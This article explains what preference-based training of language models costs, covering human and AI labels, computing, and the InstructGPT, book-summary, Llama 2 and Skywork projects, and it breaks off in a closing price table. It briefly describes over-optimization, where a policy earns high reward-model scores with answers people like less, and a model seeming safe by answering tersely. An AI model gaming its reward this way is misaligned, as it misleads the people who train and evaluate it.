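# The cost of training language models on preferences: from human labels to AI feedback and direct preference optimization

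## What preference-based training is and where the money goes

Preference-based training is a stage in building a language model. The developer shows a judge two answers to the same prompt, records which one the judge prefers, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred one. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version names George W. Bush and then produces text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built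 by training the same model further, answers in two sentences and stops.

The original form of preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made it work for neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summarizing Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the field has since grown from these methods into a broader set of techniques called post-training.

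### Why developers collect comparisons

The simplest way to teach a model good answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this training objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. SFT also requires someone who can write a good answer. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behavior that a person can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They conceded that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but argued that evaluation is again the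 easier task when the user also asks for an explanation.

A judge could score each answer out of ten instead of comparing two. Christiano's group found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

Comparing two responses is easier than writing one, but not necessarily much cheaper. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) puts the price of a human-written example at one to two times that of a human preference label. The underlying prices come from different projects, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. The ratio between them is about 0.75 to 1.5, so a comparison may even cost more. When a language model did both jobs, a written example cost twice as much as a label. The case for comparisons therefore depends more on what they can teach a model than on their price.

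### From comparisons to a trained model

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer uses the resulting model to generate answers for people to compare, and as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy (the model that the rest of the procedure trains). A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model.

The next step is to collect answers and have people label them. Stiennon's team sent labelers pairs of summaries drawn from the current policy, the starting policy, the Reddit posters' own summaries and several baselines. Ouyang's team sped this up by asking labelers to rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a labeler who reads one prompt and ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons. Because those comparisons overlap heavily, counting them can overstate how much human judgment a dataset contains.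 The overlap also made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset. They had to keep every pair from a prompt together in one training step.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single number, a score, in place of a prediction of the next token. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choices from 1952, connects those scores to people's choices:

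$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

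Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.5 and the other 0.5. Then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the probability that a labeler prefers the first is $4.48/(4.48+1.65)$, or about 73%. A gap of 3 between the scores would raise the probability to 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give 73% again, since only the gap matters.

To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

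$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of labeled comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler chose, $y_l$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. In the example above, if the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler picks the other, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores toward each other. The formula implies that labelers almost never err when the gap between scores is wide, but people make mistakes however wide the gap is. Christiano's group therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

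The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano's group judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person rate all of it. Their labelers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions because a learned reward model stood in for the person. Once the reward model takes over, the pipeline uses computing instead of labelers' time.

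In the last stage the policy learns to produce answers that score well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the quantity it maximizes is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself generates. The logarithm measures how far the policy has drifted, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times likelier than it was under the reference model, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$ points of reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is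 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions; hence the name "KL penalty".

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy trying varied answers instead of settling on one kind, and it keeps those answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on. When answers differ too much from that training data, the scores become unreliable, and the policy can get higher scores with answers that people like less. Researchers call this failure over-optimization.

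In one round of PPO, the policy receives a prompt and generates an answer, called a rollout. The reward model scores the whole answer, and the reference model supplies the probability needed to compute the penalty. A fourth model, the critic, predicts the reward. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored above the critic's prediction and lowers it for tokens in answers that scored below, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. PPO therefore uses four models at once, and in Stiennon's experiments the policy, the reward model and the critic were all the same size. The developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the cycle.

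### What the bill consists of

Cost matters especially for a technique meant partly to make models safer. Leike and colleagues wrote that an alignment method needs to be "economical", because developers have an incentive to skip training a system to follow its users' intentions if doing so costs more or makes the system less capable. Ouyang and colleagues called the performance a model loses in such training an "alignment tax", and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

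The total cost of preference-based training is a sum:

$$C = N p + C_{\text{RM}} + C_{\text{roll}} + C_{\text{upd}} + C_{\text{exp}} + C_{\text{staff}}$$

| Term | What it covers | Wages or computing |
|---|---|---|
| $N p$ | $N$ labels at a price of $p$ each | Wages if people judge, computing if a language model does |
| $C_{\text{RM}}$ | Training the reward model | Computing |
| $C_{\text{roll}}$ | Generating rollouts and scoring them | Computing |
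| $C_{\text{upd}}$ | Updating the policy and the critic | Computing |
| $C_{\text{exp}}$ | Failed and exploratory runs, with their evaluation | Computing |
| $C_{\text{staff}}$ | Researchers, engineers, and whoever instructs and checks the labelers | Wages |

The total excludes supervised fine-tuning because the cheaper alternatives generally need it too. Raghavendra and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a reward model or rollouts, directly to pretrained models. It did poorly at mathematics, but improved when they first fine-tuned the models on written examples, which took less than a tenth of the data budget.

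The price per label in a contract understates what a usable human label costs. Lambert, who bought such data while at Hugging Face, describes receiving weekly batches over six weeks under a contract he puts at around $500,000. Buyers can expect to throw out much of the early batches, which serve mainly to calibrate the instructions. His team was not ready to use the data as it arrived, and kept collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

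Published comparisons of methods tend to leave out the last two terms. Raghavendra's group assumed that each method they compared took the same amount of researchers' and engineers' time, and used only models under 10 billion parameters so that the cost of computing would be negligible compared with annotation. That is reasonable for their question, but it is weak evidence of how costs divide for a model many times larger. Exploratory runs may well be the largest computing expense. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. The Tülu 3 team ran on the order of a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on small models before it had the final one. Lambert's figure is a practitioner's estimate, and outsiders can rarely check such figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion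 on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch could estimate the cost of the final training runs from the models released, but OpenAI has not made public how it divides "training" from "research" computing.

Developers rent computing by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor, the chip that does most AI training, running for one hour. Epoch AI used about $2 per hour as the going rate in 2024 for Nvidia's H100. By Lambert's account, the developers of the model Olmo 3 tried four learning rates (the setting for how large each update is) during supervised fine-tuning, and each run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The total was $4 \times 256 \times 36 = 36{,}864$ GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at Epoch's rate, four times the cost of a single run.

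GPU-hours from different years are hard to compare because chips get faster. The petaflop/s-day instead measures the amount of computation. It equals $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day, or about $10^{20}$ operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) likened it to the kilowatt-hour. The number of petaflop/s-days is the number of GPUs times each one's peak speed in petaflop/s, times the days of training, times the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, which OpenAI usually took to be a third. The result can be off by a factor of two. On that assumption, a chip with a peak of one petaflop/s, roughly an H100, needs three days for one petaflop/s-day, which is 72 GPU-hours or about $144. At that rate, the 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model would cost less than $10,000, excluding labels, staff and failed runs.

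### How to tell whether quality fell

A saving on any of these terms means little unless we also know the quality loss, which is how much worse a model trained with the cheaper method performs than one trained with the more expensive method. Researchers measure quality loss in several ways, and each can mislead.

The most direct measure of a model's quality is the human win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer its answer to another model's. People often favor longer answers, even when they aren't better. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, though their larger model still won about 65% of the time. The same problem arises when a language model replaces the human judge, and AlpacaEval, a popular test that uses a model as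 judge, now corrects for length.

Researchers report how often a labeler or reward model agrees with human labels. People often disagree with one another, so this rate can't get very high. Ouyang's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In Stiennon's project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. An AI labeler that agrees with people 75% of the time may be doing as well as another person would.

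Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring, are cheap and repeatable but only partly resemble real use. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in the public datasets that Ouyang and colleagues examined, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Small differences in scores can also be noise. In data from the Olmo 3 project that Lambert reproduces, scores from repeated runs of the same model on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap between single runs of two models could easily be chance.

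People who rate harmlessness have to judge whether an answer could do damage, which depends on a use they cannot see. Ouyang's team stopped asking labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, because that required too much speculation, and asked narrower questions, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Even then, a model can look safe by saying little. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, their least toxic model was the one with only supervised fine-tuning, but labelers liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

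## Accounts of early projects that paid for human labels

OpenAI and Meta described four early projects in enough detail to show how much human work preference training took when people supplied all the labels. OpenAI published three of them between 2020 and 2022, on training models to summarize Reddit posts, summarize whole books, and follow customers' instructions. The fourth was Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 with versions tuned for chat. The hours, labels and computing recorded for these projects are the baseline for measuring later savings.

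### Sixty-five thousand comparisons of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took thousands of hours of labelers' time. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took an average of roughly two minutes or more.

A simple price per label would leave out much of the effort. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few labelers and discussed where they disagreed. They wrote instructions, built a website for labeling, and recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are harder to notice after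 reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement. Labelers earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, so this care added to the cost of each label.

The team sent most comparisons to only one labeler, to get as many labels as possible out of the available hours. On pairs that enough labelers had judged, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times the work. Some evidence suggests the team was right to prefer quantity. Dropping labels that labelers were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

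Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. The run included a million rollouts, each using about 28 seconds of GPU time, including updates to the policy and the critic. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 2024 rate for much faster chips, the run would cost about $15,000. If the labeling took 3,000 hours, it would cost more than the run at wages above a little over $5 an hour. Labeling therefore probably cost more than computing, although the 320 GPU-days cover a single run and the team also trained several smaller policies.

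### Splitting the task and sharing the reading

Labels cost much more when the answers take a long time to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize books that averaged over 100,000 words. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read one book and more than another hour to summarize it.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" reduced the reading labelers had to do by splitting the task. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, about 200 per book on average. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers judged one step at a time and read only the text that went into it. Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these steps. The project had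 enough human time for about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons. The same time would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

This saving lowered the quality of the summaries, but it is unclear by how much, because Wu's group had no model trained on whole books for comparison. They believed that training one would probably have been infeasible. A model that sees one passage at a time misses context. When a character in *Pride and Prejudice* is asked for her hand at a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. The book summaries often read like lists of events, and on average labelers rated them well below human-written ones, although over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7.

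Splitting also did not help with the final evaluation. To judge summaries of whole books, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and wrote their own summaries. At 13 hours per labeler per book, this took more than 1,000 hours before anyone rated the model's output.

Wu's group also timed the parts of the work, which helps explain why comparisons can be cheap in one project and expensive in another. For a short passage, reading took 2.5 minutes, writing a summary 4 minutes, and comparing two summaries 1.5 minutes. Both tasks require the reading, so a comparison took 4 minutes in total and a written summary 6.5 minutes. The larger saving came from asking for three comparisons after each reading, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison, less than a third of the time for a written summary.

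Ouyang and colleagues took this further with InstructGPT by having labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The number of comparisons, $K(K-1)/2$ for $K$ answers, grows roughly with the square of $K$, while the reading grows only in proportion to it. If reading the prompt takes $R$ minutes and reading and placing each answer takes $a$ minutes, the time per comparison is

$$t(K) = \frac{R + aK}{K(K-1)/2}$$

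Wu's timings correspond to $R = 2.5$ and $a = 0.75$. For three answers, the formula gives about 1.6 minutes, close to the 1.8 minutes the group observed.

However, the comparisons in a ranking are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so Wu's group counted a ranking of three as $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information instead of three. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of $K$ answers carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. The table applies both calculations to rankings of different lengths.

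| Answers ranked | Minutes in total | Comparisons | Seconds per comparison | Bits, at most | Seconds per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 240 | 1.0 | 240 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 3 | 95 | 2.6 | 110 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 55 | 4.6 | 72 |
| 9 | 9.25 | 36 | 15 | 18.5 | 30 |

On these assumptions, ranking nine answers instead of judging one pair cuts the cost per comparison by a factor of 16, but the cost per bit of information by a factor of only eight. Both figures are probably optimistic, because a labeler has to check the ninth answer against several others, which should take longer than placing the second.

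Ranking also reduces the computing needed to train the reward model. Ouyang's team kept all of a prompt's comparisons together in training, so the model processed each answer only once. For a prompt with nine answers, treating the pairs separately would have required processing each answer eight times.

### What InstructGPT used

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, produced the labels for InstructGPT. The team kept the group small so that it could stay in close contact with the contractors, who worked on the project full-time. The data included about 13,000 prompts with written answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 without labels for reinforcement learning. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so the 33,000 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

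As in the Reddit project, most comparisons had only one labeler, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to "cost reasons". Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so another person would have labeled many of those comparisons differently. Having several people label each one would have shown where people disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit them all.

With a small pool of labelers, the model may also learn their particular tastes. To test this, Ouyang's team divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and of people in the group left out 69.6% of the time. A second set of labelers, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. The loss from using so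 few people was therefore small, at least for other workers from the same vendors, but these results are little evidence about people who differ more from them.

The computing was cheap next to pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3:

$$\frac{4.9}{3640} \approx 0.13\%, \qquad \frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%, \qquad \frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

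This agrees with OpenAI's public statement that the procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. The procedure's reinforcement-learning stage used 12 times as much computing as its supervised fine-tuning. The percentages compare only training runs and exclude wages. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and computing, including experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they gave no figure for the data.

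Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang's team concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on training with human feedback was better value than training larger models.

### Llama 2 and labels that go out of date

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta took on more annotators and they became faster. The last three batches supplied 45% of the total.

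Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one, and recorded how much better it was. Meta had them compare two answers rather than rank many mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. It therefore gave up the saving OpenAI had made by using each answer an annotator read in many comparisons.

Meta spread the batches out over time because a reward model's scores can quickly lose accuracy as reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers, and this raises the risk of over-optimization. Touvron and colleagues therefore considered it important to collect fresh comparisons on the latest model before each new round of tuning, and they trained five successive versions this way. Researchers call such data on-policy because the answers come from the model in training or a recent version of it.

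Stiennon's team had also worked in rounds, training four successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 labels. Each set included all the earlier labels. InstructGPT relied less on repeated rounds, since most of its comparisons involved answers from supervised models and only some involved answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

On-policy collection makes labels a recurring expense for the buyer, and later labels can be less useful than earlier ones. As Llama 2 improved, annotators more often found its two answers almost equally good, and such labels are hard to learn from. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better. When the annotator had marked the difference as negligible or was unsure, it matched 55% of the time, close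 to the 50% expected from guessing. The average example also grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because Meta deliberately collected longer conversations, so annotators had nearly twice as much text per example. Even so, the reward models were still improving as data accumulated, so more labels were still useful.

Meta's experience also led it to spend less on written answers, and it stopped collecting them for supervised fine-tuning after 27,540 examples. The team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, which suggested moving annotators to comparing answers.

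Meta gave no prices, but Lambert estimated the cost of the labels in his newsletter, Interconnects. His post *Llama 2* originally put it at about $20 million, assuming roughly market rates from a vendor, although the summary at the top gives about $25 million. He soon lowered the estimate to about $8 million, explaining in *Llama 2 follow-up* that he had confused prompts with turns and had not adjusted for the roughly four turns per conversation in Meta's data.

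The corrected figure of $8 million does not exactly match either account of the error. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, and dividing it by two, the factor given in a note on the original post, gives $10 million. The $8 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Lambert also guessed that the whole project cost between $20 million and $45 million.

Pretraining all the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. At $2 an hour, which is probably high for that chip, this comes to $6.6 million. If Lambert's rough estimate is about right, Meta spent about as much on labels as on the computing for pretraining. This changes the impression InstructGPT gives, because preference training can take up a large share of the budget even when it uses a tiny share of the computing.

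### Buying labels from a vendor

Stiennon's team recruited and trained its own labelers, but most developers buy labels from a company that manages the workforce. Lambert describes the six-week, $500,000 contract mentioned earlier as small. The buyer discards part of the early batches, but the data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

The need for on-policy data leaves little room for delay in this schedule. A buyer must have its training and evaluation systems ready before the first delivery, because the data becomes outdated while it waits to be used. A team that decides it wants the labels a month later often cannot postpone, since vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Written examples for supervised fine-tuning are easier to buy because they train a base model directly, so their timing matters less.

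Vendors have had more demand than they can meet. According to Lambert, they favor well-known customers with large budgets, and often discount the first batches to win a client. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data or anything made with it. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model. However, his account is based on experience during a rush for data, and he expects buying to become more efficient.

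### Missing prices and comparison groups

These accounts show what real projects used, including the training and supervision of labelers, which calculations from list prices leave out. They are much weaker evidence that the money was well spent. In the Reddit project, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. But the supervised model was trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for free. A fair test would have used the same thousands of hours to write good summaries and trained a model on those, but Stiennon's team ruled that out as "prohibitively expensive".

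Wu's group ran such a test on short passages with a 6-billion-parameter model. The same labelers wrote summaries and made comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries, and a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. By the group's timings, the 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons took about 1,380 hours and the 20,000 written summaries about 2,170, so the better model needed 36% less human time. The test doesn't count the extra computing for the reward model and reinforcement learning, and it covers only the easiest part of summarizing a book.

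Neither OpenAI nor Meta published what it paid per label in these projects. Ouyang's team gave precise figures for computing but none for wages, and Touvron and colleagues mentioned only "significant computational and annotation resources". Disclosure has improved little since. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

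## What a human label and an AI label cost

The available prices per label come from vendors' price lists, smaller projects and practitioners' estimates. Several appear in papers that compare the costs of human and AI labels. These papers use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a language model, the AI labeler, makes the comparisons instead of a person.

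### How a language model labels a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the labeling step by step. The Google team used PaLM 2, a family of the company's models, to judge pairs of Reddit summaries, among other tasks. PaLM 2 had no special training as a judge, so its instructions for the task came entirely from the prompt.

The prompt contains instructions, optional worked examples, and then the post and the two summaries to judge. Short instructions tell the model only to choose the better summary. Detailed instructions, similar to those human raters receive, also define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The detailed prompt without worked examples averaged 830 tokens. The post and summaries took up 304 words, or roughly 400 tokens, so about half the prompt was instructions.

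The prompt ends by asking the model to explain which summary is better, and the model writes a rationale, on average 61 tokens long. A program adds this rationale to the original prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and runs the model again. In this second run the program only reads the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token. The probability that the first summary is better is then

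$$P(\text{first is better}) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

If the labeling model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, normalizing over those two tokens gives "1" a probability of 0.75. The reward model can learn directly from this number, which carries more information than a bare choice.

The program then swaps the two summaries and repeats both runs to correct position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If summary A gets 0.75 in the first order and 0.45 in the second, its label is the average, 0.60. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first position. The smallest did so for 56%, almost always the second.

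Position bias adds to the cost of AI labels beyond the extra runs. When the two orders give conflicting answers, their average tends to land near 0.5, and the reward model learns little from it. The two orders agree on 82% of pairs with the largest model and 44% with the smallest, so each consistent label costs 1.2 times the nominal price with the largest model and 2.3 times with the smallest. A small labeler therefore saves less than its price per token suggests.

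Other groups used fewer tokens. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) randomized the order of the answers instead of running every pair both ways. Over a large dataset, this keeps position bias from favoring either answer, but the bias can still make an individual label wrong. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had the model judge pairs in batches to save money. Pairs in a batch can share one set of instructions, which made up about half of Lee's prompt.

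### The price of one label in 2023

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost using OpenAI's September 2023 prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done their labeling. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) = \$0.057$$

They rounded this to $0.06. The factor of two accounts for the two orders, but the formula leaves out the second run in each order, when the model reads the whole prompt again with its rationale. Those runs add 891 input tokens per order and bring the cost to about $0.11. The table shows how much each step adds. The first row uses an estimate of the short prompt's length.

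| Procedure | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at GPT-4's 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions, one order, no reasoning | 450 | 1 | $0.014 |
| Detailed instructions, one order, no reasoning | 830 | 1 | $0.025 |
| Detailed instructions, one order, written reasoning | 1,721 | 62 | $0.055 |
| Detailed instructions, both orders, written reasoning | 3,442 | 124 | $0.111 |

A developer can reach $0.057 by having the model state its choice right after the rationale, which avoids the second run. Using more tokens does not always produce better labels. With both orders included, detailed instructions and reasoning roughly quadrupled the cost and raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, but averaging over 16 rationales per order cost far more and lowered agreement.

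For the human price, Lee's group used the rates of Google Cloud's labeling service, which averaged about $0.11 per 50 words:

$$304 \times \frac{\$0.11}{50} = \$0.67$$

OpenAI's labelers spent roughly two minutes or more on each comparison of Reddit summaries. At that pace, $0.67 a pair brings in at most about $20 an hour to cover wages, management and profit, so the price is probably for faster and less careful work than OpenAI's.

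By the published formula, the AI label was 12 times cheaper than the human one. Including the second run, it was six times cheaper.

### How much of the saving comes from cheaper models

The same procedure can be priced for any model. If $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the prices in dollars per million input and output tokens, the cost per label, including the second run, is

$$c = \frac{3442\,P_{\text{in}} + 124\,P_{\text{out}}}{10^6}$$

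In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues reported a price of $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023. If output tokens cost four times as much as input, a GPT-4o label costs just under $0.01, 68 times less than the human price of $0.67. Replacing the person with GPT-4 accounts for a factor of six, and the fall in model prices for another factor of 11. This split assumes that GPT-4o judges at least as well as GPT-4 and that human prices stayed the same. In *Lecture 7* of his post-training course, Lambert describes human labor costs as roughly flat while models keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

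*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a simpler task. Labeling 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility toward immigrants with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $28, or about $0.001 per comment. Crowdworkers cost $0.083 per comment, 77 times as much. But each label required only two yes-or-no questions about one short comment, so $0.001 is probably too low an estimate for comparing two long answers.

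The total cost fell much less than the price per label, because the group used the cheap labels to build a larger dataset. It trained classifiers on 24,774 AI labels, compared with 3,800 human ones. The human training labels cost $316, about 11 times the $28 spent on labels from GPT-5.2.

### Prices from other projects

For AlpacaFarm, a system for testing training methods on simulated human feedback, Dubois and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested 34 people and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Median pay was $21 an hour, and comparisons for 10,000 instructions cost $3,000, or $0.30 each. If all of that went to wages, each comparison took about 51 seconds.

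The group's AI labels came from 13 simulated annotators, which combined different models and prompts. The paper gives the price of 1,000 labels as $6 in its description of the training data and $12 in its description of evaluation. The only difference is that the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, which should not halve the price. Crowdworkers' labels therefore cost between 25 and 50 times as much as the AI labels.

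Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), a team at Tencent, reported a much larger saving in *HRLAIF*. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 pairs. Labeling a prompt with gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, cost ¥0.32. They estimated that human labeling cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators judging each one, and about ¥150 per prompt. These figures do not match, since 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥226.8. The per-prompt figure may assume two annotators per pair, which would give ¥151.2.

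By the corrected total, human labels cost about 700 times as much as the model's. But people could rank all nine answers at once instead of judging 36 pairs separately, which would take about a sixteenth of the time, based on timings recorded by OpenAI's book-summary team. That would reduce the human cost to around ¥15 per prompt, about 45 times the model's.

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, estimated that each human-labeled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay, so the estimate understates the value of the work. The annotators could use search engines and language models, so some "human" labels were made with AI help.

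The Skywork paper also shows how to divide a $50,000 budget, assuming $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for automatic filtering. It suggests buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels, and filtering several million more pairs. The labels alone use up the $50,000, so the filtering would cost tens of thousands of dollars extra. The assumed AI price is high compared with other projects' prices, probably because Skywork's prompts included up to eight human-labeled examples and the team combined repeated judgments from several models.

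Lambert gives the highest estimate for human labels, $1 to $10 or more per prompt. He estimates that AI feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01 per prompt, but does not specify a task for either figure.

| Source | Date of prices | Task | Human price | AI price | What the human price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Pair of Reddit summaries | $0.67 | $0.057, or $0.11 with the second run | List price for one rater |
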